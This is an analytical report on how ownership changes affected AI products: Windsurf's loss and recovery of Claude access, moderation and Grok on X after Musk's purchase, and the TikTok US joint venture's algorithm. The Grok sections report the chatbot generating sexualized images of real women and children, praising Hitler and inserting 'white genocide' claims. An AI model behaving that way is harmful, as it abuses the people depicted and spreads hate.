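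Customers with their own key paid Anthropic's standard API rates and used no Windsurf credits, according to the software vendor Flexprice. Pro customers paid this on top of their $15 monthly subscription. The total depended on use and could rise quickly. Akshat Agarwal, a Windsurf vice president, said users of other products with API pricing had reported spending the price of a Pro subscription "in just a couple hours". He was promoting Windsurf's flat rates at the time, so he was probably describing heavy users. Developers also found the arrangement more complicated than choosing a model that Windsurf supplied.

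Some customers left. The startup founder Ronald Mannak moved to Cursor because Claude 4 was easier to use there, according to The American Bazaar. Agarwal said that Windsurf saw no significant drop in usage, although he called Claude's return the "users' #1 request and frustration" in TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025). Both statements could be true if most customers switched to another model and kept working, but steady usage doesn't show that the other model's answers were as good.

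Techzine put Windsurf's annual revenue at $100 million in April, and the buyer put it at $82 million in July. The two sources may not count the same things, so their figures don't show for certain how much business Windsurf lost.

### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, explained the decision at a TechCrunch conference within days. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to use what it had for lasting partnerships. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), he confirmed that the reported purchase was the main reason.

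When Mohan announced the cutoff, he had said that Windsurf wanted to pay Anthropic "for the full capacity". Payment would not have met Kaplan's main objection, which was about who would soon own Windsurf. The company could not promise to remain independent while it was negotiating a sale.

Anthropic seems to have objected specifically to OpenAI as an owner. The capacity shortage may have been real, and Anthropic was adding infrastructure from Amazon to relieve it. A shortage explains why Anthropic had to ration Claude, but not why Windsurf lost access while Cursor, Copilot and Devin kept it. Competition does not explain the choice either, because Claude Code, which Anthropic had launched in February, competed with all four products. Anthropic even supplied Copilot, which belongs to Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner.

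The Decoder suggests another motive, that Anthropic wanted to keep data generated by Claude away from OpenAI. This is plausible, but Kaplan did not give it as a reason in his reported remarks. OpenAI later had a similar worry about SpaceX.

Anthropic could have made the cutoff conditional on the sale closing. Windsurf's customers would then have kept the Claude 3.x models, because the sale never closed. But Anthropic would meanwhile have used scarce capacity on a customer it expected to lose. Kaplan gave Cursor as his example of a lasting partner, according to VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition*. SpaceX bought Cursor's maker the following year, so a supplier's guess about which customers will stay independent can easily be wrong.

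### Google takes the founders, Cognition takes the company

The OpenAI deal collapsed on July 11. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its exclusivity period, during which Windsurf could not pursue other offers, had expired (Garfinkle, 2025, *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*).

OpenAI's deal with Windsurf had run into a conflict with OpenAI's partnership agreement with Microsoft. The agreement would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology, and Windsurf's executives objected. OpenAI asked for an exception, but Microsoft refused because Windsurf competed with Copilot, according to Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal*. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* treats the problem with Microsoft as only part of the reason the deal failed.

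On the same day, Google announced a deal to hire Windsurf staff and license the company's technology. Google paid about $2.4 billion and took no stake in Windsurf, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent* explains that the money covered several years' pay for the people who moved and a non-exclusive licence to the technology.

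Windsurf's customers still had contracts with the same company, Exafunction Inc., under the same owners. Most of the 250 employees stayed, and Jeff Wang, the head of business, became interim chief executive. But Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a group of researchers had gone to Google. Wang wrote that the company had lost "our founders and our research team". It had launched its first in-house models, the SWE-1 family, two months earlier, and some of the people best able to improve them had probably left.

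The following Monday, July 14, Cognition announced an agreement to buy the rest of Windsurf. According to Windsurf's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), the acquisition included the intellectual property, product, trademark and remaining team. Cognition could buy the intellectual property because Google had only licensed it. Google's deal would not normally have triggered a change-of-control clause in a customer's contract. Cognition's purchase might have, but the founders and researchers had left three days earlier.

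The companies did not publish the terms of the sale, so it is unclear whether Cognition bought Windsurf's shares or its assets. The difference would have mattered to customers whose contracts restricted assignment.

### Claude's return

Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, promised on the day of the announcement that Windsurf would have "full access to the latest Claude models", as SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025) reported. Wang said in a video that Windsurf and Anthropic were friends again. On July 16, Windsurf gave all paying users direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, 43 days after Mohan had announced the cutoff.

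There is good evidence that the reported sale, which never happened, caused customers to lose access to Claude. Kaplan gave it as the main reason, and comparable products kept Claude during the same weeks, so a general shortage or the retirement of old models is an unlikely explanation. By contrast, Anthropic's later rule on owners from certain countries applies only once companies from those countries own more than half of a business.

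The reason Anthropic restored Windsurf's access to Claude is less clear. It may have done so because OpenAI had dropped out, because it trusted Cognition, which already had direct access to Claude 4 for Devin, or both. OpenAI dropped out on a Friday and Cognition stepped in on the Monday, so Windsurf spent only a weekend without a prospective buyer. A longer gap would have helped show whether OpenAI's exit was enough on its own.

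Either way, customers had a better choice of models after the sale to Cognition than in the weeks before it. A customer who compared only June with August might have credited Cognition with an improvement that mostly restored the choice customers had lost because of a different buyer's interest.

### The models Cognition chose

Wang described Windsurf as a neutral "Switzerland" among competing models in Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025). Windsurf's selection of models supports that description. Its JetBrains plugin added Claude Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in December, alongside models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In 2026 Cognition added a fast version of Claude Opus 4.7.

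Neither the announced defaults nor the usual promotions favoured Claude. Cognition made OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the default for a week after its release, according to the company's announcement of the model. On December 11, Wang said the company would make GPT-5.2 "the default across Windsurf". Less than two weeks later, Cognition announced in *Windsurf Wave 13* (2025) that its own SWE-1.5 Free would replace SWE-1 as the default. The two December announcements are hard to reconcile unless different groups of users had different defaults.

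These choices don't show that Cognition's purchase made the product favour the owner's models. Windsurf had begun to offer its own models before the sale, and the GPT defaults coincided with new releases that paying customers could use free for a limited time. In October 2025, a bug in the JetBrains plugin wrongly set Cascade to SWE-1, which a user could easily have mistaken for the new owner promoting its own model.

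In the first half of 2026, Cognition gave customers the option of letting it choose the model for them. Its router, Adaptive, sends simple tasks to cheaper models and harder ones to more capable models. Cognition's *Introducing Adaptive* recommends it as the best default for most users who want to stay within their usage limits all month. Adaptive charges a fixed rate per token, a small unit of text, whichever model answers. This makes costs easier to predict, but it also lets Cognition keep more of the money when it picks a cheaper model. According to Cognition's documentation, Adaptive is off for enterprise customers until an administrator enables it. The documentation now recommends a different option for most users, Fusion, which pairs a leading model with a cheaper assistant.

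### From Windsurf to Devin Desktop

On June 2, 2026, Cognition renamed the editor Devin Desktop. Its *Devin Desktop FAQ* told customers that "Nothing is getting removed." The editor remained, but Cognition had rewritten the main AI feature from scratch. *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* (2026) introduced Devin Local as the successor to Cascade, the old agent, which customers could use until July 1. Anyone testing how the feature changed under Cognition would need to treat this rewrite as a separate event from the sale, which happened almost a year earlier.

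The new version also runs other companies' agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Agent. Wang wrote on Product Hunt that Cognition was "doubling down on our neutrality".

Windsurf's old web address now redirects to Cognition's site. DevTools Review's *Windsurf Is Now Devin Desktop* (2026) advises companies to update security reviews and contracts that still name Windsurf. The article also reports that the Pro plan rose from $15 to $20 a month. Cognition had said prices would not change with the new name, so the increase probably came with an earlier revision of its plans. DevTools Review's *Tabnine vs Windsurf (Devin Desktop) (2026)* (2026) reports that the product was still on sale at $20 when the site last checked, on December 1, 2026.

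In November, Cognition launched Devin Bots, agents that can oversee software projects for days or weeks. They compete with Anthropic's Duet and OpenAI's Dots, according to Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet*. Cognition now competes directly with two of its model suppliers. When Kaplan objected in 2025 to selling Claude to a company that OpenAI would own, Anthropic was already supplying several of its own competitors.

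## Twitter after 2022: moderation and outside research

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on October 27, 2022, and renamed it X the following year. Researchers had been collecting its public posts for years, so they could compare the platform before and after the sale. Customers of Cursor and Windsurf could not easily make the same comparison for their editors.

X has long used AI to choose the posts in each user's feed and to look for posts that break the rules. xAI's chatbot, Grok, followed in November 2023. The law firm CMS notes in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* that building a version of Grok into X brought the model to a much wider audience.

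### Fewer people behind the filters

Twitter's safety configuration depended on staff as well as software. Moderators judge posts that the filters cannot classify, and engineers keep the filters working. *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, published by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, contains figures supplied by X. Since the sale, X had cut its trust and safety staff worldwide by a third and its safety engineers by 80%. It directly employed fewer than half as many moderators as before, and its public policy staff had shrunk by almost 80%.

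X also took 20% longer to respond to user reports of hateful posts, and 75% longer for reports about direct messages.

The new owner clearly decided on most of these cuts, although some people resigned. Other technology companies, including Meta, also laid off staff that winter, so Twitter's old owners might have made some cuts too. The figure for moderators covers only direct employees, not contractors. Staff numbers are also a poor measure of what users saw, because a filter can keep running for months after the engineer who built it leaves.

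### Counting hate speech before and after

For *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) collected English-language posts containing terms from a list of slurs. They sampled short, randomly chosen periods each day from January 1, 2022, to June 9, 2023, when Musk's time as chief executive ended. They then used Perspective, a Google classifier that scores text, to remove posts that scored below 0.7 for toxicity or were probably sexual.

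The researchers read 100 posts from before filtering and judged 44 clearly harmful, compared with 91 of 100 after filtering. The remaining errors included posts by people objecting to a slur and by members of the targeted group using it about themselves.

A rise in slurs could simply mean that people were posting more, so the researchers also sampled posts containing the everyday words "thing", "any" and "tell".

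| Average | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate posts per week | 2,179 | 3,246 | About 50% more |
| Comparison posts per week | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | 8% more |
| Likes on hate posts per week | 4,158 | 7,066 | 70% more |
| Likes per hate post | 2.4 | 2.7 | 13% more |
| Likes per comparison post | 9.3 | 10.0 | 7% more |

The rise in hate posts was still 44% when the researchers left out the worst week, and about 50% when they left out reposts or used a different Perspective score. They say in their abstract that likes doubled, but they report a 70% rise in their results.

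Posts with transphobic slurs rose by 260%, those with racist slurs by 42% and those with homophobic slurs by 30%. These figures are less certain than the total because the whole hate sample held about 3,000 posts, roughly 40 a week, and only a small share of them were transphobic. The study also missed coded language and the more than two-thirds of the platform's posts that are not in English.

Musk had promised to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". Hickey and colleagues tested whether he had succeeded by looking for accounts that used identical strings of hashtags, shared the same reposts or posted at the same times. Such accounts posted about as much after the sale as before. A tool that rates how bot-like an account is gave higher scores to 100 random accounts from after the sale than to 100 from before, but the difference was not significant when the sample favoured accounts that posted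 often. Posts tagged with cryptocurrencies and stocks, which often contain spam, had been declining but began to rise. These results do not support the claim that Musk defeated the bots, and only weakly suggest that their number grew.

### Ownership, layoffs and events

The rise in hate speech began shortly before Musk took over, so his layoffs and rule changes cannot have started it. The pending sale might have started it, since Musk had said he would loosen moderation and some users may have acted in anticipation. Hickey and colleagues suggest this possibility but make no causal claim.

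Outside events explain some of the peaks. The US midterm elections took place less than two weeks after the purchase. In April 2023, transphobic posts surged during a boycott of the beer brand Bud Light over an advertisement featuring the transgender performer Dylan Mulvaney. That same month, X deleted protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. The study cannot separate the effect of the boycott from that of the deletion. Records of how many reported posts X removed before and after the policy change would help, but X holds them.

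Neither the election nor the boycott explains why hate speech stayed high from the autumn until at least the following May, because the election was over by then and the boycott began only in April. A lasting cause is more likely. X had fewer safety staff and had reinstated some influential accounts suspended for promoting hate, while many users had left for Mastodon and other rivals. Musk decided on the layoffs and reinstatements, and some users probably left in reaction to him. It is therefore reasonable to think the change of owner contributed to the rise, but these data don't show how much each decision added.

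### Reach, ranking code and Community Notes

X responds to such counts by arguing that the number of hateful posts matters less than how many people see them. Under its policy of "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach", it leaves more posts up but promises to show hateful ones to fewer users. Musk said in December 2022 that views of hate speech were continuing to fall.

Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the sale, so they used likes as a substitute. In data from 2023, the correlation between a post's likes and views was 0.61. If X had been limiting the reach of hateful posts, their average number of likes should have fallen. It rose slightly instead, a change that was borderline statistically significant. Total likes on these posts increased mostly because there were more of them.

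This counts against X's claim but doesn't disprove it. A post could reach fewer people and still get as many likes if a larger share of them liked it. X could have settled the question by publishing view counts for both periods and its definition of hate speech. The definition matters because X now treats "cisgender" as a slur, which few researchers would.

The company also points to its ranking code, part of which it published in March 2023. This was more than Twitter had released before the sale, and it showed outsiders some of the signals the system used. But the release left out the trained models and the data behind them, so nobody could use it to reproduce a real feed or confirm that X was running the same code. The published code may also be out of date, since X has announced a switch to a ranking system based on Grok, which the European Commission is examining (SCL, *European Commission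 investigates Grok and X recommender systems*).

The likes data are only indirect evidence about ranking, because likes depend on both what the system showed users and what they chose to like. A proper before-and-after comparison would need the feeds that similar users received in both periods.

Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to misleading posts, began under another name in 2021, so X cannot credit it to the sale. It also addresses a different problem from slurs, which usually make no factual claim that a note could correct.

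### The end of free research data

In 2023, Twitter ended academics' free access to its API, which had let their software request posts in bulk. Hickey and colleagues lost access partway through their study. Their comparison sample shrank from 25 minutes of posts a day to five, and they had to leave out December 2022 and discard 80% of the earlier data to make the periods match.

Anyone who wanted to repeat the study for a later year had to pay for access or find another method. One tier of access cost $5,000 a month (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*). X's terms banned scraping, the automated collection of posts from its website. The change removed the best way to check X's later claims about hate speech, bots and ranking.

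The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives qualified researchers a right to public data from very large platforms. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing such research. It objected to X's narrow eligibility rules, slow application reviews, tight quotas and ban on scraping. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* adds that X had too few staff to handle the applications.

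In July 2026, the European Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act. X promised eligible researchers free access, faster decisions and an end to the contractual ban on their scraping, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit. The EU's board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, and the Commission clarified several points in response.

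Bekavac and Palmieri doubt that free access will be enough. They compared the data TikTok sends to a user's browser with the data it gives researchers, and found that researchers received 32 of 186 fields. The missing fields included moderation labels and signs that the platform had lowered a post's ranking. If X's new access has similar gaps, researchers could count slurs again but still could not test the claim about reach. Within weeks, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts had also become unavailable. Hateful posts that X or its users have deleted since 2023 may be just as hard to recover, so part of the gap in the record is probably permanent.

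The audit is another weak point. X received the only critical report in the first round of DSA risk audits, and then changed auditors.

### Posts become training data

In September 2023, X changed its privacy policy to say that it could use public posts to train AI models. New terms of service in November 2024 made the permission explicit. X could therefore train its chatbot on posts from people who had joined Twitter a decade earlier, before the chatbot existed. Users could opt out in their settings, but X had turned the permission on by default.

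Ireland's data protection regulator went to court in August 2024 over X's use of people's posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop training Grok on posts it had collected from European users between May 7 and August 1 of that year. The agreement did not cover users elsewhere.

The supply of users' posts to xAI has a fairly strong link to the sale. Twitter under its old owners would have had no obvious reason to give posts to xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 and which remained a separate company until it bought X in March 2025. Twitter might still have treated users' posts as AI training data, as many platforms began to do in those years.

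### Who set Grok's limits

xAI marketed Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other AI systems refused. Its limits were therefore looser than those of its rivals by design, and xAI could change them for everyone on X by editing the system prompt.

Two failures in 2025 showed how quickly changes to Grok's instructions could affect its replies. In May, Grok began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised edit to the prompt. In July, it praised Hitler. xAI traced this to an update that included an instruction not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

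After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general later used them in a lawsuit against Musk's companies. The suit quotes an instruction to "assume good intent" and another stating that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean a person is underage.

Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

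### The image-editing failure

On December 29, 2025, X released a feature that let users edit pictures by instructing Grok. People used it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs. On January 3, DW quoted a post from the Grok account admitting "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*).

Several groups counted the sexualized images that Grok generated. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers the days around the launch. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample from the first 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate.

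| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | People in minimal attire, in about 20,000 images | 53% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of men, women or children, in a sample of 20,000 | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million images |
| The New York Times | Posts with sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |

The percentages differ partly because they are based on different definitions. A person in a swimsuit, for example, might count under one definition but not another. By all three measures, the same problem still occurred on a very large scale.

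The nonprofit's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 such images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could add to the error. Vergnolle gives 23,000 as a minimum, which the method does not support.

On January 9, X restricted Grok's image generation on its platform to paying users. On January 14, it said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X also promised to block users from creating such images where they are illegal, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

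The restrictions left gaps. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still generated images of real people undressed, and the Virginia lawsuit alleges the same. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 images of children were still accessible on X as of January 15. xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it reports offenders to the police and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

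The 2022 sale helps explain why Grok was on X, since Musk controlled both companies. It does not explain the weak limits on images, which xAI chose more than three years later and which also affected its own app. SpaceX's takeover of xAI could not have caused the failure either, because it came afterward, in February 2026. X added an audience, because Grok posted its pictures in public replies that the person in the photograph and everyone else could see.

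### What regulators did

Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation a week later. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). During the investigation, it found that unverified accounts could sometimes open pornography that X was supposed to keep from children, and X fixed the problem at once. Ofcom said the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has not yet made a finding on illegal content.

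The European Commission opened its own case on January 26, partly to determine whether X sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports under the DSA and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission had not decided the case by early December.

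Under outside pressure, X promised Ofcom in May 2026 that it would review user reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content in Britain within 24 hours on average, and 85% of them within 48 hours, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). Ofcom had relied partly on evidence from civil society groups, which had kept monitoring the platform without free access to its data.

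In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that X had met the targets in its first quarterly report, but that Ofcom remained concerned about how effectively it removes illegal posts. A moderator can review a reported post within an hour and still wrongly leave it up. To judge whether moderation has recovered since the staff cuts, Ofcom would need to check the accuracy of a sample of X's decisions as well as their speed.

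## TikTok in the United States: a sale with conditions on the algorithm

TikTok's main AI feature is the For You feed, which picks short videos for each user, mostly from people the user does not follow. On January 22, 2026, a new joint venture took over the American app from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created it. Unlike the sales of Cursor, Windsurf and Twitter, this one was required by law, and the new company announced its plans for the algorithm on closing day.

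### The law behind the sale

Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could use ByteDance to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. ByteDance had until January 19, 2025, to divest TikTok's American business. If it did not, companies that distributed or hosted TikTok would risk penalties of up to $5,000 per American user.

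The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel explains the test for an acceptable sale in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026). The President must determine that no foreign adversary controls the app any longer. He must also determine that the sale rules out any "operational relationship" with former affiliates that a foreign adversary controls, including cooperation on a recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

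The law does not regulate what the feed shows. A federal appeals court upheld it in December 2024, with opinions by Ginsburg and Srinivasan (2024), and observed that content on TikTok "could in principle remain unchanged after divestiture". A new owner could also change the feed greatly without violating the law.

President Trump delayed enforcement several times and approved the outline of a deal in September 2025. The law firm Thompson Hine noted at the time that the framework agreement was not public.

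Two investors in rival companies and a former ByteDance employee are suing over the deal. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), they allege that the government turned away a $20 billion bid from a group led by the businessman Frank McCourt, although the winners paid $14 billion. McCourt had proposed to make the app less focused on holding users' attention, so Americans might have had a noticeably different feed if his group had bought it.

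### Who owns the venture and who runs what

Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investment firm MGX manage the venture and hold 15% each. ByteDance holds 19.9%, just under the law's limit of 20%. Other investors, including the computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and affiliates of the investment firms Susquehanna and General Atlantic, hold the remaining 35.1%. ByteDance is the largest single shareholder, as Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) points out, but the three managing investors together hold 45%.

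The venture has a board of seven, most of them American, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026). One director is Shou Chew, who runs the TikTok business that ByteDance still owns in the rest of the world.

| Part of the American app | Who controls it since the closing |
|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm | The venture runs and retrains it. ByteDance reportedly still owns it |
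| Content moderation | The venture |
| US user data | The venture, in Oracle's American cloud |
| Advertising, online shopping and marketing | ByteDance's existing US subsidiaries |
| Connections with TikTok in other countries | ByteDance's existing US subsidiaries |

The ownership of the algorithm is the least certain part of the deal. Trivium China could not tell from the venture's announcement who owned it. The petitioners, citing The New York Times, say that ByteDance kept the algorithm and licenses it to the venture. According to a later Hiru News story, Reuters reported in September that ByteDance would give up control of the algorithm, but ByteDance could do that and still own it. If there is a licence, ByteDance has in effect become the model supplier to an app it used to run. Without seeing the terms, outsiders cannot know whether ByteDance could end the licence or object to changes.

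Fortune (2026) traces much of this plan to Project Texas, a 2023 proposal in which ByteDance offered to store American data in the United States, set up an independent board and let US officials examine its code. Oracle was also a partner in that proposal, but it did not yet own part of the company whose code it would help inspect.

### Retraining on American data

The venture promised to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on US user data. A recommendation model learns from records of what people watch, skip and like, and predicts which videos will hold each user's attention. Training on American records alone could change those predictions, but it would not necessarily change the software's design or the goal its engineers set for it, so the retrained feed could look much the same.

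The venture's announcement, which the site aggregoctt reposted, states the commitment in one sentence. That sentence gives no dates, does not define which records count as US user data, and sets no standard for judging the result.

No public document shows when, or whether, the venture finished retraining the algorithm. In early February, a TikTok spokeswoman said the algorithm had not changed since the investors took over, according to NHPR's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). On March 6, the venture's general counsel, AnnaLou Tirol, told the White House that the retraining was under way, so it may have begun between the two statements. In July, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote in the summary of its opinion that the venture "has revised" the algorithm, but in the body that it "is revising" it.

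This vagueness has had legal consequences. A 2022 law bans TikTok from federal government devices if ByteDance, or a company it owns, develops or provides the app. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that ByteDance had not developed the current American version, because the venture was revising the app's most important software component. It also decided that a 19.9% stake does not make ByteDance an owner, a reading that Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked. The White House budget director then allowed TikTok on government devices from August 10 (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*).

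The office took its facts about the retraining from Tirol's letter and did not mention any independent test of the algorithm. It acknowledged that its reading of the law could come into question if the facts turned out different.

### Oracle as host and inspector

Oracle keeps the algorithm and US user data in its American cloud. Tirol wrote in her letter that ByteDance's staff and systems may not directly access or retrieve data from it.

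The former employee, who is suing under a pseudonym, alleges that ByteDance still gets data. He says the venture's data scientists are mostly new and inexperienced, so they work with ByteDance staff, some in China, to write searches of American user data, and often send the results back for testing and bug fixes. He says the data ByteDance can access is aggregated, such as totals, rather than one person's viewing history.

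He and Tirol could both be right. A ban on *direct* access would not stop someone at the venture from running a search and passing on the totals. But the law refers to any agreement on data sharing, so this indirect route might also violate it.

No court has yet tested his account. The government asked the judges to dismiss the case, arguing that the petitioners had sued too late and lacked standing, meaning a legally sufficient injury. In July the judges left that request to the panel that will hear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, and the case was still open in November. If the government wins on either argument, the court may never decide whether the allegations are true.

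Oracle also helps the venture continually review the source code of its American apps. This review could find a hidden channel that sends data abroad. It is less suited to finding political bias in the feed, because the ranking also depends on the model's weights, which engineers cannot read like ordinary code.

The amount of code is another difficulty. In 2024, TikTok told the appeals court that a new team of engineers would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain the platform. TikTok was fighting the law at the time and had reason to stress the obstacles, but the petitioners now cite its statement to argue that the venture must still rely on ByteDance's engineers.

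The petitioners also found that Apple's and Google's app stores still listed a ByteDance subsidiary, TikTok Pte. Ltd., as the publisher of the American app. In Apple's store, the app had the same identification number as in Serbia, Pakistan and many other countries. These listings, which anyone with a phone can check, suggest that Americans did not get a separate app, but they do not show who controls the servers that choose their videos.

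Oracle's reviews may well be thorough, because it has technical access and a reputation to protect. But it owns 15% of the company it is reviewing, and the reviews take place in a system it hosts. When the venture announced the reviews, it did not promise to publish the findings.

### Outside certification

The venture also promised to have outside experts audit and certify its privacy and cybersecurity programme, and to follow security requirements from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to Tirol's letter, the venture has hired American experts to do this and to look for vulnerabilities in the code. The Office of Legal Counsel relied on their work as a safeguard but did not name the experts or describe any results.

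Of the four commitments, certification comes closest to an independent check, provided that the experts have no stake in the venture. But it concerns data protection, so even a perfect certificate would not show users whether the feed had begun to favour one political party.

### The new privacy terms

TikTok published a new privacy policy around the time the sale closed. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) scored it against the 2024 version. The new policy was about as complete and just as favourable to the company, but it scored lower on transparency and user protection.

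Most of that decline came from one edit. The 2024 policy allowed other companies in TikTok's corporate group remote access to user data only "as needed", and the 2026 policy omits this limit. The edit loosens what the company may do but is not evidence that anyone's access has grown. The omission is still odd, because the sale was meant to keep ByteDance away from American data.

The other change is the collection of users' precise GPS positions, which the petitioners allege the venture and ByteDance jointly approved soon after the closing. They say TikTok had collected such data before but stopped after a scandal in which ByteDance employees tracked journalists. If the former employee is right about the joint approval, ByteDance still helped decide what data the app collects after the sale.

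Oversight of children's data may also change. In August, ByteDance and TikTok settled a children's privacy case with the Justice Department for $400 million, including $100 million due only once a court cancels an earlier consent decree against TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Settles Children's Privacy Case With US for USD400 Million* (2026). The settlement has no clear connection with the sale, but cancelling the decree would end a court order that outsiders could use to hold the app to its duties.

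### Missing videos in the first week

Within days of the closing, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos about raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and about Alex Pretti, a protester shot dead in Minneapolis. Some could not upload videos critical of President Trump, and others could not send private messages containing the word "Epstein". Many blamed Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison, an ally of the president. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and lawmakers in the European Union called for investigations.

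TikTok blamed a power failure at a US data centre for an outage that began at about 4 a.m. Eastern time on January 25, three days after the sale closed. The outage came during a winter storm that cut power across much of the South and the mid-Atlantic. Oracle has three data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, which lay in the storm's path.

Eight academics tested this explanation in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*. They counted public posts from January 1 to 29 that contained the words "ice", "alex pretti", "renee good" (a woman killed by an ICE agent), "trump" or "epstein". For comparison, they counted posts with "recipe" and "oscar". They had view counts for more than 100,000 videos in total.

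Posts on every topic, including recipes, fell almost to zero on January 25. Mentions of ICE, Pretti and Good recovered about 24 hours later, and views of political and nonpolitical videos fell and rebounded together. A political filter would not have hidden recipes, so the outage explains the sudden drop much better.

The study could have missed a narrower kind of suppression. If TikTok had hidden some anti-Trump videos while pro-Trump ones multiplied, the count for "trump" might have stayed the same. The researchers also had no access to private messages, so they could not test the complaint about "Epstein" there. They did not see anyone's For You feed either.

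The storm would have happened under any owner, but the sale may still have contributed to the outage. According to the petitioners, the venture attributed its technical problems to moving data into Oracle's data centres. If the move made the app more fragile, some users lost their videos because of the new arrangement, though not because of their politics.

### An audit of reach in April

Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, looked for slower and less obvious suppression. From April 3 to 28, they tracked 67 accounts that had taken sides on Trump, immigration enforcement, or Israel and Palestine. Every hour they recorded the views, likes and other public counts of the accounts' recent videos, collecting 556,946 observations of 2,753 videos.

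The researchers first analysed the data in the usual way, treating every hourly view count as independent evidence. One side of the Israel-Palestine debate appeared to get less reach, meaning views per follower, and the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was less than one in 10^140. But a video's count at 3 p.m. is nearly the same as its count at 2 p.m., so most of the observations added no new information. When the researchers assigned accounts to sides at random, this method still found a "significant" gap 95% of the time.

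Ibrahim and Girmay therefore compared the accounts using a single figure for each. The gaps disappeared on all three topics. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got more likes, shares and saves per view than opposing accounts, which suggests that their audiences were keen rather than that their posts were being hidden.

The result rules out only large effects. On Trump, the study compared 17 accounts on one side with 14 on the other. When accounts from opposite sides are paired, the pro-Trump account had the greater reach in about 54% of pairs, close to an even split. With so few accounts, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 75%. The immigration sample, with 11 accounts, was too small to support any conclusion.

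The audit began ten weeks after the closing, so it also cannot show whether anything had changed. Even a clear gap in April might already have existed under ByteDance.

### The missing comparison

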